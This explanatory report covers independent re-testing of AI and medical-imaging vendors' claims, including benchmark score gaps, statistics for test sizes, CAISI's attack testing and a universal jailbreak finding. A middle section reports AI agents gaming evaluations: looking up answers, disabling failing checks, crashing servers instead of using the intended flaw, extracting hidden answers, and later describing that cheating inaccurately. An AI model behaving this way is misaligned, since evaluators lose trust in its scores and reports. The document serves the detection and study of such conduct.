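For *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Yu, Mohajer and Eng searched for every peer-reviewed study from 2015 to early 2021 that tested such a program on outside images. They found 86 algorithms. Performance fell for 70 (81%); if the differences were only chance, about half should have improved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (just under half) and at least 0.10 for 21 (about a quarter). The reviewers looked for study features associated with larger drops and found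 none, so a hospital could not have identified the fragile algorithms by reading how researchers had tested them.

A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covered 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, of which only 77 allowed a direct comparison. In those, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The two reviews agree well, but they probably share many studies, so the second adds less confirmation than it seems to.

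Reviews of single diseases show how much the drop can vary. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* pooled studies of software that detects stomach cancer in images from a camera inside the body. Sensitivity was 91% in internal tests and 82% in external ones, so the share of cancers missed doubled from 9% to 18%. Specificity fell from 93% to 83%. Only four studies supplied the external figures, and the reviewers found signs of publication bias among them, so some results may never have been published.

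*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports that pooled sensitivity for lupus, an immune disease, was only slightly lower in studies with external tests (90%) than in those with only internal tests (92%). But the prediction interval for external sensitivity, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 32% to 99%. A hospital that expected 90% sensitivity based on the average would be taking a large risk.

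Some programs do as well or better when tested on outside data. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review on an eye cancer, all three externally tested models roughly matched or beat their internal results. The largest improvement may have come from differences between the two groups of patients, so a test at a single new hospital can make a program look better than it is, as well as reveal its weaknesses. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* reports both gains and losses. A program that reads brain scans rose from 96.4% accuracy to 98.2% at another hospital. One that analyses handwriting fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages absent from its training data, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

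These studies differ from government re-tests in ways that could bias the estimate in either direction. Many of the algorithms were research projects, and a company may improve a program before selling it, so the drop for commercial products may be smaller. But researchers who test their own program can often choose the outside hospital and decide whether to publish, which would make the published drops too small. Nobody can properly repeat this analysis for products on the American market, because the audit of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices found peer-reviewed publications for only 12.

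### Developers' benchmark scores and outside runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond with its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used another evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The comparisons for the other seven developers were as follows.

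| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

None of the seven differences was statistically significant. Epoch's scores had standard errors of two to three points, so the comparison for any single model could easily have missed an exaggeration of that size. Across all seven models, the developers' scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a margin of error of about two points if the errors are independent. An average exaggeration of five points on this benchmark is therefore unlikely.

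Choosing one model per developer left out at least one large mismatch. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to different test settings.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue's project for the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, made a broader comparison, matching developers' scores with outside scores for the same model and benchmark. Across 194 pairs, the developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. CAISI's published checks of developers' scores have been of Chinese models, so its results are not evidence that Chinese companies exaggerate more than American ones.

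The five points are less certain than the narrow interval suggests. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that language models did much of the matching, and that an audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards the reasoning versions of models. If a developer reports a model's score with long reasoning and the outside tester used a quicker setting, the difference caused by those settings looks like exaggeration.

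Test settings can change a score by far more than five points. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of reasoning games with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard software, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPQA-Diamond leaves little room for such differences, which may be why Epoch found a smaller gap than SPAR did.

Smaller comparisons also show mostly minor gaps and a few large ones. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a language model of the same name, re-ran rival models to check its test software. Across 18 published scores, the median difference was about two points in either direction. Two coding scores differed by roughly 13 points, which the paper attributes to differences in how answers were generated or cleaned up.

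In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection, with about 102,000 results. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Separate organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than 5%. This result is not clearly worse than SPAR's, because they did not report which side was higher and their threshold makes no allowance for chance. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a score, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, so nobody can tell how much of a gap comes from exaggeration.

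An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Noise alone would make developers' scores too low as often as too high, but they are more often too high. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) re-scored embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with a range of plausible prompts. Most of the published scores were above the median of that range. A developer who tries several prompts and reports the best score will get this result without being dishonest or breaking any rule.

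Claims to beat a rival are less reliable than single scores because they depend on two measurements. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included re-runs of the competing models under one common set-up. Three of the six claims that failed in government re-tests were comparisons with other companies' products.

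These benchmark comparisons mostly repeat public tests, so, unlike a government test on held-out data, they cannot rule out contamination. They can show that developers report their scores fairly accurately, but not that the models are as capable as the scores suggest.

### A small average gap and a wide spread

Vendors' figures usually hold up to within a few points when somebody repeats the test on the same material with the same settings, but performance usually falls when the patients, lighting or tasks change. This is true both in the government cases and in the studies that did not pick out suspicious products. In radiology, the best-studied field, the typical fall was about five points, and a quarter of the algorithms lost at least ten.

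Even the typical fall can matter, because a program that goes from 95% accuracy to 90% makes twice as many mistakes. But the spread should worry a buyer more than the average, because subtracting five points from every advertised figure would underrate some products and greatly overrate others. The lupus software's average hardly changed between internal and external tests, yet a hospital could not safely predict whether its own copy would catch a third of cases or nearly all of them.

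## Which test methods exposed the gaps?

Most re-tests that exposed a gap changed something the vendor had chosen. Six of the 11 comparable claims failed or held only under narrower conditions, and in all six the testers used new photographs, different patients, poorer light or other benchmarks. Repeating the vendor's test exposed no gaps in these cases, but it made the testers' other results easier to trust.

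| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the vendor's test | Mistakes, undisclosed settings, a faulty installation | Unsuitable or contaminated test data |
| Held-out data | Worse performance on new material | Weaknesses on material unlike the new data |
| Results by subgroup | Uneven errors behind a good average | Differences in groups with few test cases |
| Errors at the threshold in use | A product that misses its promised error rate | How good the product would be at another setting |
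| Human attackers | That a protection can fail | How often ordinary attackers would succeed |
| Reading test records | Cheating, refusals and broken tasks | Anything the records leave out |

### Repeating the vendor's test as a control

A product may score badly because the tester set it up wrongly. CAISI reproduced two of GLM-5.2's published scores to rule this out. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists faults that can degrade a language model without anyone noticing, such as too much compression or bugs in the software that runs it. Commercial hosts can introduce the same faults. The guide advises evaluators to compare a small trial run with published scores and investigate any large difference.

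The London eye-screening study had a stricter control. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researchers sent each vendor 6,268 old images without the diagnoses. Each vendor ran its software on them, the researchers ran the same software on a hospital server, and the two sides compared outputs. Only systems whose outputs agreed went on to the main test. Comparing outputs is better than matching an average, because two runs can get the same score while disagreeing about individual patients. It also makes it hard for a vendor to blame a bad result on the installation. But the checks and repairs took 101 days on average, and 218 days for the slowest system.

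### How many cases does a test need?

The number of cases depends mostly on the size of the gap. Suppose a vendor claims an accuracy of *p*₀ and the true figure is *p*₁. An agency wants at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim (a one-sided 5% test) and an 80% chance of catching this false one (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of cases is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

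For a claimed 98% and a true 95%, this gives

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 0.84 × 0.218) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 190

An exact calculation requires somewhat more cases. If the true figure were 97%, the agency would need about 1,400, because smaller exaggerations take more cases to prove.

A small test can expose a large gap. Workado's detector caught 53% of AI-written text outside academia. A detector that catches 98% would miss two or more passages out of ten only 1.6% of the time, while one that catches 53% would do so 98% of the time. Ten AI-written blog posts would therefore have been enough to discredit a claim of 98% detection, but not to measure the detector's true rate, since catching five out of ten is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

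### Rare errors

Face recognition vendors promise error rates so low that a test may produce no errors. Under the rule of three, if *n* independent comparisons produce no false match, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claim of a false match rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false match.

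A single false match raises the requirement to about 47,000 comparisons, and a good product can easily have one. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the promised rate, the product would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 comparisons without an error. An agency that required zero errors in 30,000 comparisons would fail most products of that quality, so it should plan a larger test and allow a few errors.

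### Why repeated images count for less

The rule of three assumes that the comparisons are independent, and comparisons that share a face are not. A tester who photographs 246 people once each and compares every pair gets 30,135 comparisons. That total looks large enough only because each person appears in 245 of the comparisons. One person whose face the software easily confuses with others could cause dozens of false matches. If nobody like that is among the 246, the tester will miss the problem. For 30,000 comparisons that share no faces, the tester would need 60,000 people.

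Extra photographs of the same person add even less. Suppose a test uses *m* photographs of each person, and ρ measures how alike the results for one person are, from 0 (no more alike than for different people) to 1 (always the same). The photographs are then worth about

total photographs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten photographs of each of 100 people and ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 photographs are worth about 182. If the software always gives the same result for the same person, they are worth 100. A vendor that reports how many images it tested should therefore also report how many people they show.

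NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates two sources of variation in language models' test scores: differences between questions and inconsistent answers to the same question. Repeating questions reduces only the variation from inconsistent answers.

If a model always got the same 160 questions right on a 200-question benchmark, a tester would reproduce its 80% score every time. But as an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions, that score has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Repeating the test would not reduce this error, so the tester would have to write new questions to learn more. If a second model had an 80% chance of getting each question right, its standard error would also be 2.8 points after one run, but would fall to 0.9 after ten.

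The right margin of error depends on whether the claim is about the benchmark itself or about similar questions more broadly. NIST found that the common formula, which treats the questions as a random sample, is valid for the broader claim but gives margins that are too wide for a score on the benchmark itself. NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. This method relies on more assumptions, but it gives narrower margins for the broader claim and can help identify questions that may be faulty.

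### Subgroups and thresholds

A large test can still include too few cases from some groups to compare results between them reliably. Fajtl and colleagues planned the London study around proliferative disease, the rarest and most dangerous kind. With 100,000 screening visits, they expected 200–300 such cases each among white and South Asian patients, but only 100–150 among Black patients. The lower ends of the margins of error could have differed by up to five percentage points between groups, even if the software worked equally well for all. Doubling the number of visits cut that difference to about one point.

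Testing many groups creates false alarms too. If an algorithm treated 50 groups exactly alike, separate tests at the usual 5% level would flag two or three of them. The London researchers allowed for this by requiring a p-value below 0.0001 before they called a difference between groups real.

Subgroup results and threshold checks revealed faults that average accuracy could not, for example in Cognitec's police software and the face matchers in the 2024 identity trial. Distinguishing a false match rate of 3 in 10,000 from that trial's target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent comparisons, with the same error risks as before. A bank could run that many with its customers' photographs, but a small buyer probably could not.

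### Human attackers

None of these formulas works for attacks, because attackers choose the inputs. All 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against GLM-5.2 failed. The rule of three would put the success rate below about 10%, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same pool. A real attacker looks for attacks outside that pool, as CAISI did with some success using an automated system.

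CAISI also values red-teaming competitions, in which people compete to develop new attacks. Skilled people at Britain's AI Security Institute found the most serious gap of this kind so far, a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that testing with a list of old jailbreaks might have missed.

Testers can exaggerate too. If they try 31 attacks and report only the best result, part of that result will be luck. For its published attacks, CAISI used one set of scenarios to pick the best attack for each model and another set to measure that attack's success.

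### How CAISI caught agents cheating

An AI agent can write code and may be able to search the internet, so it can sometimes score points on a test without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI found when it searched its old test records for such cases.

CAISI had too many records to read by hand, so it used three language models to review each one, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). The models received the complete transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently succeeded.

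CAISI found two kinds of cheating. The first, which it calls solution contamination, was looking up the answer. In one hacking challenge, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and searched it for the secret string it was supposed to obtain by breaking into a system. OpenAI's o3 was asked to fix a bug and looked up a later version of the program in which it was already fixed. A model can do this even on a benchmark released after its training, so checking the training data for contamination would not catch it.

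The second was grader gaming, or satisfying the automatic scoring without doing the job. GPT-4o was meant to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and still earned the point. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was meant to fix a fault that made a check in a program fail, but it disabled the check instead.

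| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These rates are minimums, since the reviewers may have missed some cases, and they are averages across models. All five cases of disabled checks and similar tricks on SWE-Bench Verified came from o4-mini, which succeeded that way on about 1% of the 498 tasks it attempted. Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string, but CAISI found no guess that worked.

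On the first two benchmarks, cheating was too rare to explain the gaps between Chinese and American models. GPT-5 found answers to three of Cybench's 40 tasks online, which could account for at most 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over Kimi K2 Thinking. On CVE-Bench, cheating inflated scores by about five points on average, enough to reverse a close ranking. Several models used the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so closing those loopholes would remove much of the problem.

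Newer models still try to cheat in hacking tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). All five that it checked made attempts, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates cover attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's success rates. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability tests and knows of no successful cheating in those results.

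Asking a model about its behavior is a poor substitute for reading the record of what it did. When the institute questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, as Opus 4.7 had written nothing about the action in 87% of the cases where it cheated.

### When cheating voids a score

Detecting cheating does not always make a test result usable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

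| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It estimated from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

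### When the test makes a model look worse

Test records also reveal faults that lower scores. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model did unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges. When the researchers read some low-scoring transcripts, they found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of the refusals, because models word them in many ways. Staff from CAISI and the British institute helped write the paper.

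Some benchmark tasks are faulty. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents act as airline customer service staff. Half of its 50 tasks had faults, such as ambiguous instructions, database errors or reference answers that broke the airline's policy. 13 agents were tested, and on average they completed 20.8% of the tasks on all five attempts. That average rose to 40.0% when the researchers removed the faulty tasks, so the average on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%.

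Part of that rise was almost inevitable, because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average even if the tasks are sound. But the researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand, and another team had already reported many of the same faults.

Scoring errors can distort results similarly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in one set of software tasks that caused a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict marking in another benchmark that caused a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. Both errors are larger than the gap in the SPAR comparison, where developers' scores exceeded outsiders' by an average of five points.

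### Prompts, scaffolds and budgets

The setup can change the result even when the tasks and scoring are sound. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without Z.ai's recommended prompt. Because that prompt calls for a short, exact answer, some of the loss may have come from answers the grader could not recognise, but CAISI did not report how much.

An agent's test score can depend on which tools it is given and how much text it may process. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which supplying a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. They also cite evidence that agents' scores on hacking tasks rise steadily with each tenfold increase in the text they may process. If each tenfold increase added ten points, two honest testers could report scores about three points apart just because one allowed twice as much text.

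NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. The international network's guide builds on the draft and gives more detail on setup. It says testers should always score every model's answers the same way, but may vary the prompts to find the best each model can do. A single standard prompt suits other questions, such as how well the models respond to that prompt.

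Testers who adjust the setup can mistake chance for improvement. If chance moves a model's score by about two points from run to run, the best of ten equally good prompts will appear about three points better than average. The guide therefore tells evaluators to tune prompts on one part of the benchmark and report the score on the rest, which they have not looked at. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning as a starting point. It also asks evaluators to record rejected settings. A vendor that follows these rules will publish lower scores than a rival that reports its best run.

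### When is a gap the tester's fault?

A gap is the tester's fault if it disappears when the tester corrects the setup without changing the tasks. For example, CAISI would have been to blame for a low mathematics score if it had ignored a prompt that Z.ai published for anyone to use. The vendor is more responsible if its score depends on software or settings that customers cannot get. If the gap remains under the vendor's own settings and appears only on new tasks, the vendor's claim was probably too broad.

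Refusals are harder to classify because their meaning depends on the claim being tested. A refusal is a real failure and should lower the score if the claim is that a model helps security staff. But when a model is claimed to be too weak to be dangerous, counting refusals as failures makes it look safer than it is, especially if users can download the weights and remove the refusals.

A second tester can help confirm a finding, as UK AISI did when it got a result close to CAISI's for GLM-5.2's hacking ability. However, CAISI runs its agent tests on Inspect, software that UK AISI developed and also uses, so a weakness in Inspect could affect both institutes' results.

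The cause of the PortBench gaps is less certain, because CAISI did not report running that test with a developer's own scaffold. Records of the failed runs would show whether DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 wrote bad programs or ran out of budget before they finished. Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators restricted access to such records, which would let them check this without making the private tasks public.

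## What does an agency need in order to re-test?

To re-test a vendor's claims, an agency needs the vendor's test records, which Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to see. It also needs the product itself, unseen test material, skilled staff and permission to publish. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had most of these for decades in its work on cars, so it is a useful comparison for the AI agencies.

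### How the EPA checks carmakers' figures

Carmakers test most new models themselves and report the fuel economy and emissions to the EPA. The agency reviews the results and repeats about 15–20% of the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, according to the government's fuel economy website.

A sample of that size works because large carmakers sell many models. Suppose the EPA picked cars at random and never missed an inflated figure. If a company inflated the figures for ten models, the EPA's chance of catching at least one would be

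1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

at a 15% sampling rate, and 89% at a 20% rate. If the company inflated only one, it would probably escape. AI developers release only a few leading models a year, so an agency that sampled them at the EPA's rate would miss most exaggerations. It would have to test every leading model.

In 2012 the EPA's tests led Hyundai and its sister company Kia to lower the fuel economy ratings of most of their recent models. Most ratings fell by one or two miles per gallon, and the largest cut was six. The main fault was in the coastdown test, in which a car rolls freely on a track while engineers measure how quickly it slows. The US government alleged that the companies had picked favourable results from many runs instead of averaging them. In 2014 the companies agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and give up emissions credits worth over $200 million.

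Laboratories use the coastdown result to set the resistance of the rollers on which they test a car. An agency that accepts the maker's coastdown figure and repeats only the laboratory test will reproduce any error in that figure. Agencies that re-test AI face the same problem whenever they use the vendor's threshold or answer key.

Volkswagen's deception was harder to catch because repeating the official emissions test would have given another pass. From the 2009 model year, software in its American diesel cars recognised the test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. It turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

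Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit, found the excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars in 2014 by driving them with portable measuring equipment. The researchers could not make Volkswagen explain the results, but the EPA and California's regulator could, because they had the power to withhold approval of the next year's diesels. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to using software to cheat emissions tests. The EPA then warned all carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without telling them which conditions.

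### The power to obtain the product

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model, and the agency can order the carmaker to hand over cars for testing. The EPA also borrows cars from their owners, so that it can test cars the carmaker has had no chance to prepare.

An AI agency can re-test a released product by buying it or downloading its weights. It needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off. In Britain and the United States, that help is voluntary.

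Voluntary access can be extensive. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. Cooperative developers can also fix a faulty setup, and they are more likely to disclose weaknesses that testers would not have thought to look for. But a developer with something to hide can decline. Of the 25 companies invited to the London eye-screening study, 17 declined, and doing so did not affect their right to sell.

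Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. The office can demand access through the developer's online interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

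This power is still much narrower than the EPA's. The AI Office can use it to check whether a company is complying with the law, but only if the information the company has supplied is insufficient. It can also use it to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. Neither use is a routine test before sale, and Article 92 doesn't require the developer's engineers to help. The best arrangement would probably be voluntary cooperation backed by the power to compel access, since a developer has less reason to refuse if it knows the agency can insist.

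Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late for some dangers, because the company may already have been using the model internally. An agency that can test a product only once it goes on sale would miss that period of internal use.

### Test material that stays private

The photographs in NIST's face recognition tests never leave its own computers. To test a closed language model, however, an agency usually sends its questions to the developer's servers, so a private question may no longer be private after its first use. The agency can ask the developer to promise not to store the questions, or the two can agree on a secure computer that neither fully controls. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require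 the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

Preparing good material takes a lot of expert time. To distinguish a claimed accuracy of 98% from a true 97%, an agency needs about 1,400 cases. If three doctors each spent five minutes on every case to settle the right answer, that would take

1,400 × 3 × 5 minutes = 350 hours

before anybody had tested a product. A health service that already grades its patients' images can avoid most of this cost, as the NHS did. An agency with no service of its own has to pay for it, and then pay again when developers have seen too many results from the same collection.

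### Money, staff and computing

CAISI has a small budget for its job. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for AI at NIST (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which may include money from other sources, and considers that too little for the tasks the government has assigned it. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year with overheads, the whole $15 million would pay for 50 people.

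The centre has some political support for more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a congressional hearing in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

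Britain already spends about that much. In 2025 its AI Security Institute had a budget of roughly £66 million a year, about six times CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees that year, but many were lawyers and policy officials who write guidance and enforce the Act. The Office buys some of its testing expertise from outside, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

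Neither the FTC nor the FDA could take on routine re-testing without hiring. Their total staff numbers are a poor guide to what they could test. The FTC's budget request for 2026 covered about 1,100 employees, who also handle mergers and ordinary fraud. In 2023 it created an Office of Technology, a small group of engineers and data scientists who support its lawyers. The FDA employs many more scientists, but its AI research programme develops test methods rather than routinely re-testing products.

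A shortage of specialists is usually a bigger obstacle than a shortage of computing power. At the median prices, the 23 completed attacks by the two Astra models on the Zero Energy test network cost under $7,000 in computing. The British institute's specialists had spent five months preparing the network. Such specialists can also work for the companies they test, which pay far more than governments do. In March, CAISI was publicly inviting AI specialists to come forward, according to *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026).

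### Speed

A careful test that takes three months can describe a model that the company has already replaced, whereas a car stays on sale in much the same form for a year or more. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared 31 days after the model did, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month. OpenAI published its rating of GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out.

Most of the delay comes from preparation, which an agency can do in advance. Once Zero Energy existed, the British institute needed only four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it. The London eye-screening researchers spent much more time installing and repairing each vendor's software. A standing programme would do this work once for each vendor and then only check updates, as NIST does when developers send new versions of their face recognition software.

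### Freedom to publish

American car buyers see the official fuel economy figure on the window label, so a correction reaches the people who relied on the old one. Buyers of AI products learn of a correction only if an agency decides to publish it, and ministers can interfere with that decision as easily as vendors can.

In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports of an order for CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), made the same appeal in public. CAISI went on to publish assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 in September, so any such order had not permanently stopped all publication. But all three reports assess Chinese models and include American ones only for comparison, so they were little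 help to an American customer who wanted to check an American developer's figures.

In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna connects the problem with turnover in CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job of running CAISI four days after starting it in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Khanna first says that Fall resigned, but later cites reports that the White House forced out both Burns and Fall. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Without those documents, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may limit what the centre tests or publishes.

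The letter relies on press reports for much of this, and Khanna belongs to the opposing party. But the complaint about publication came from Budd, a member of the president's party. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, also recommends that Congress protect the centre's mission from political turnover.

A new law could give CAISI's director a fixed term and require the centre to publish every completed assessment by a set deadline, leaving out only details that would help attackers. Extra money would not ensure publication, since a centre with $100 million could still withhold its assessments. The British institute has been more stable, but it is also part of a government department, and ministers could redirect it.

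### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to let private assessors into their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give an outside team access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms of METR's access in October. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and the use of internal systems, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic excluded the architecture because METR also works with its competitors and a leak would be damaging, but it can make exceptions. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*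 (2026) reports that the rest of METR's staff are kept separate from the six.

OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower assignment. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

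| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Most internal tools and systems | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A few models, selected tests and records |
| What the company may remove | Information in categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
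| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic decides what falls into a category | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| May the assessor describe the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's terms, as written, are clearly better for the public. OpenAI's rules on conversations are the most worrying, because employees often know where a test is weak. If someone not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors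 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Transluce's terms leave a different gap, because the public will not see the results of its testing on at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed to each request.

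In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That seems right, and though the work may be useful, a customer checking OpenAI's figures should not count it as an outside test.

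#### Redactions in practice

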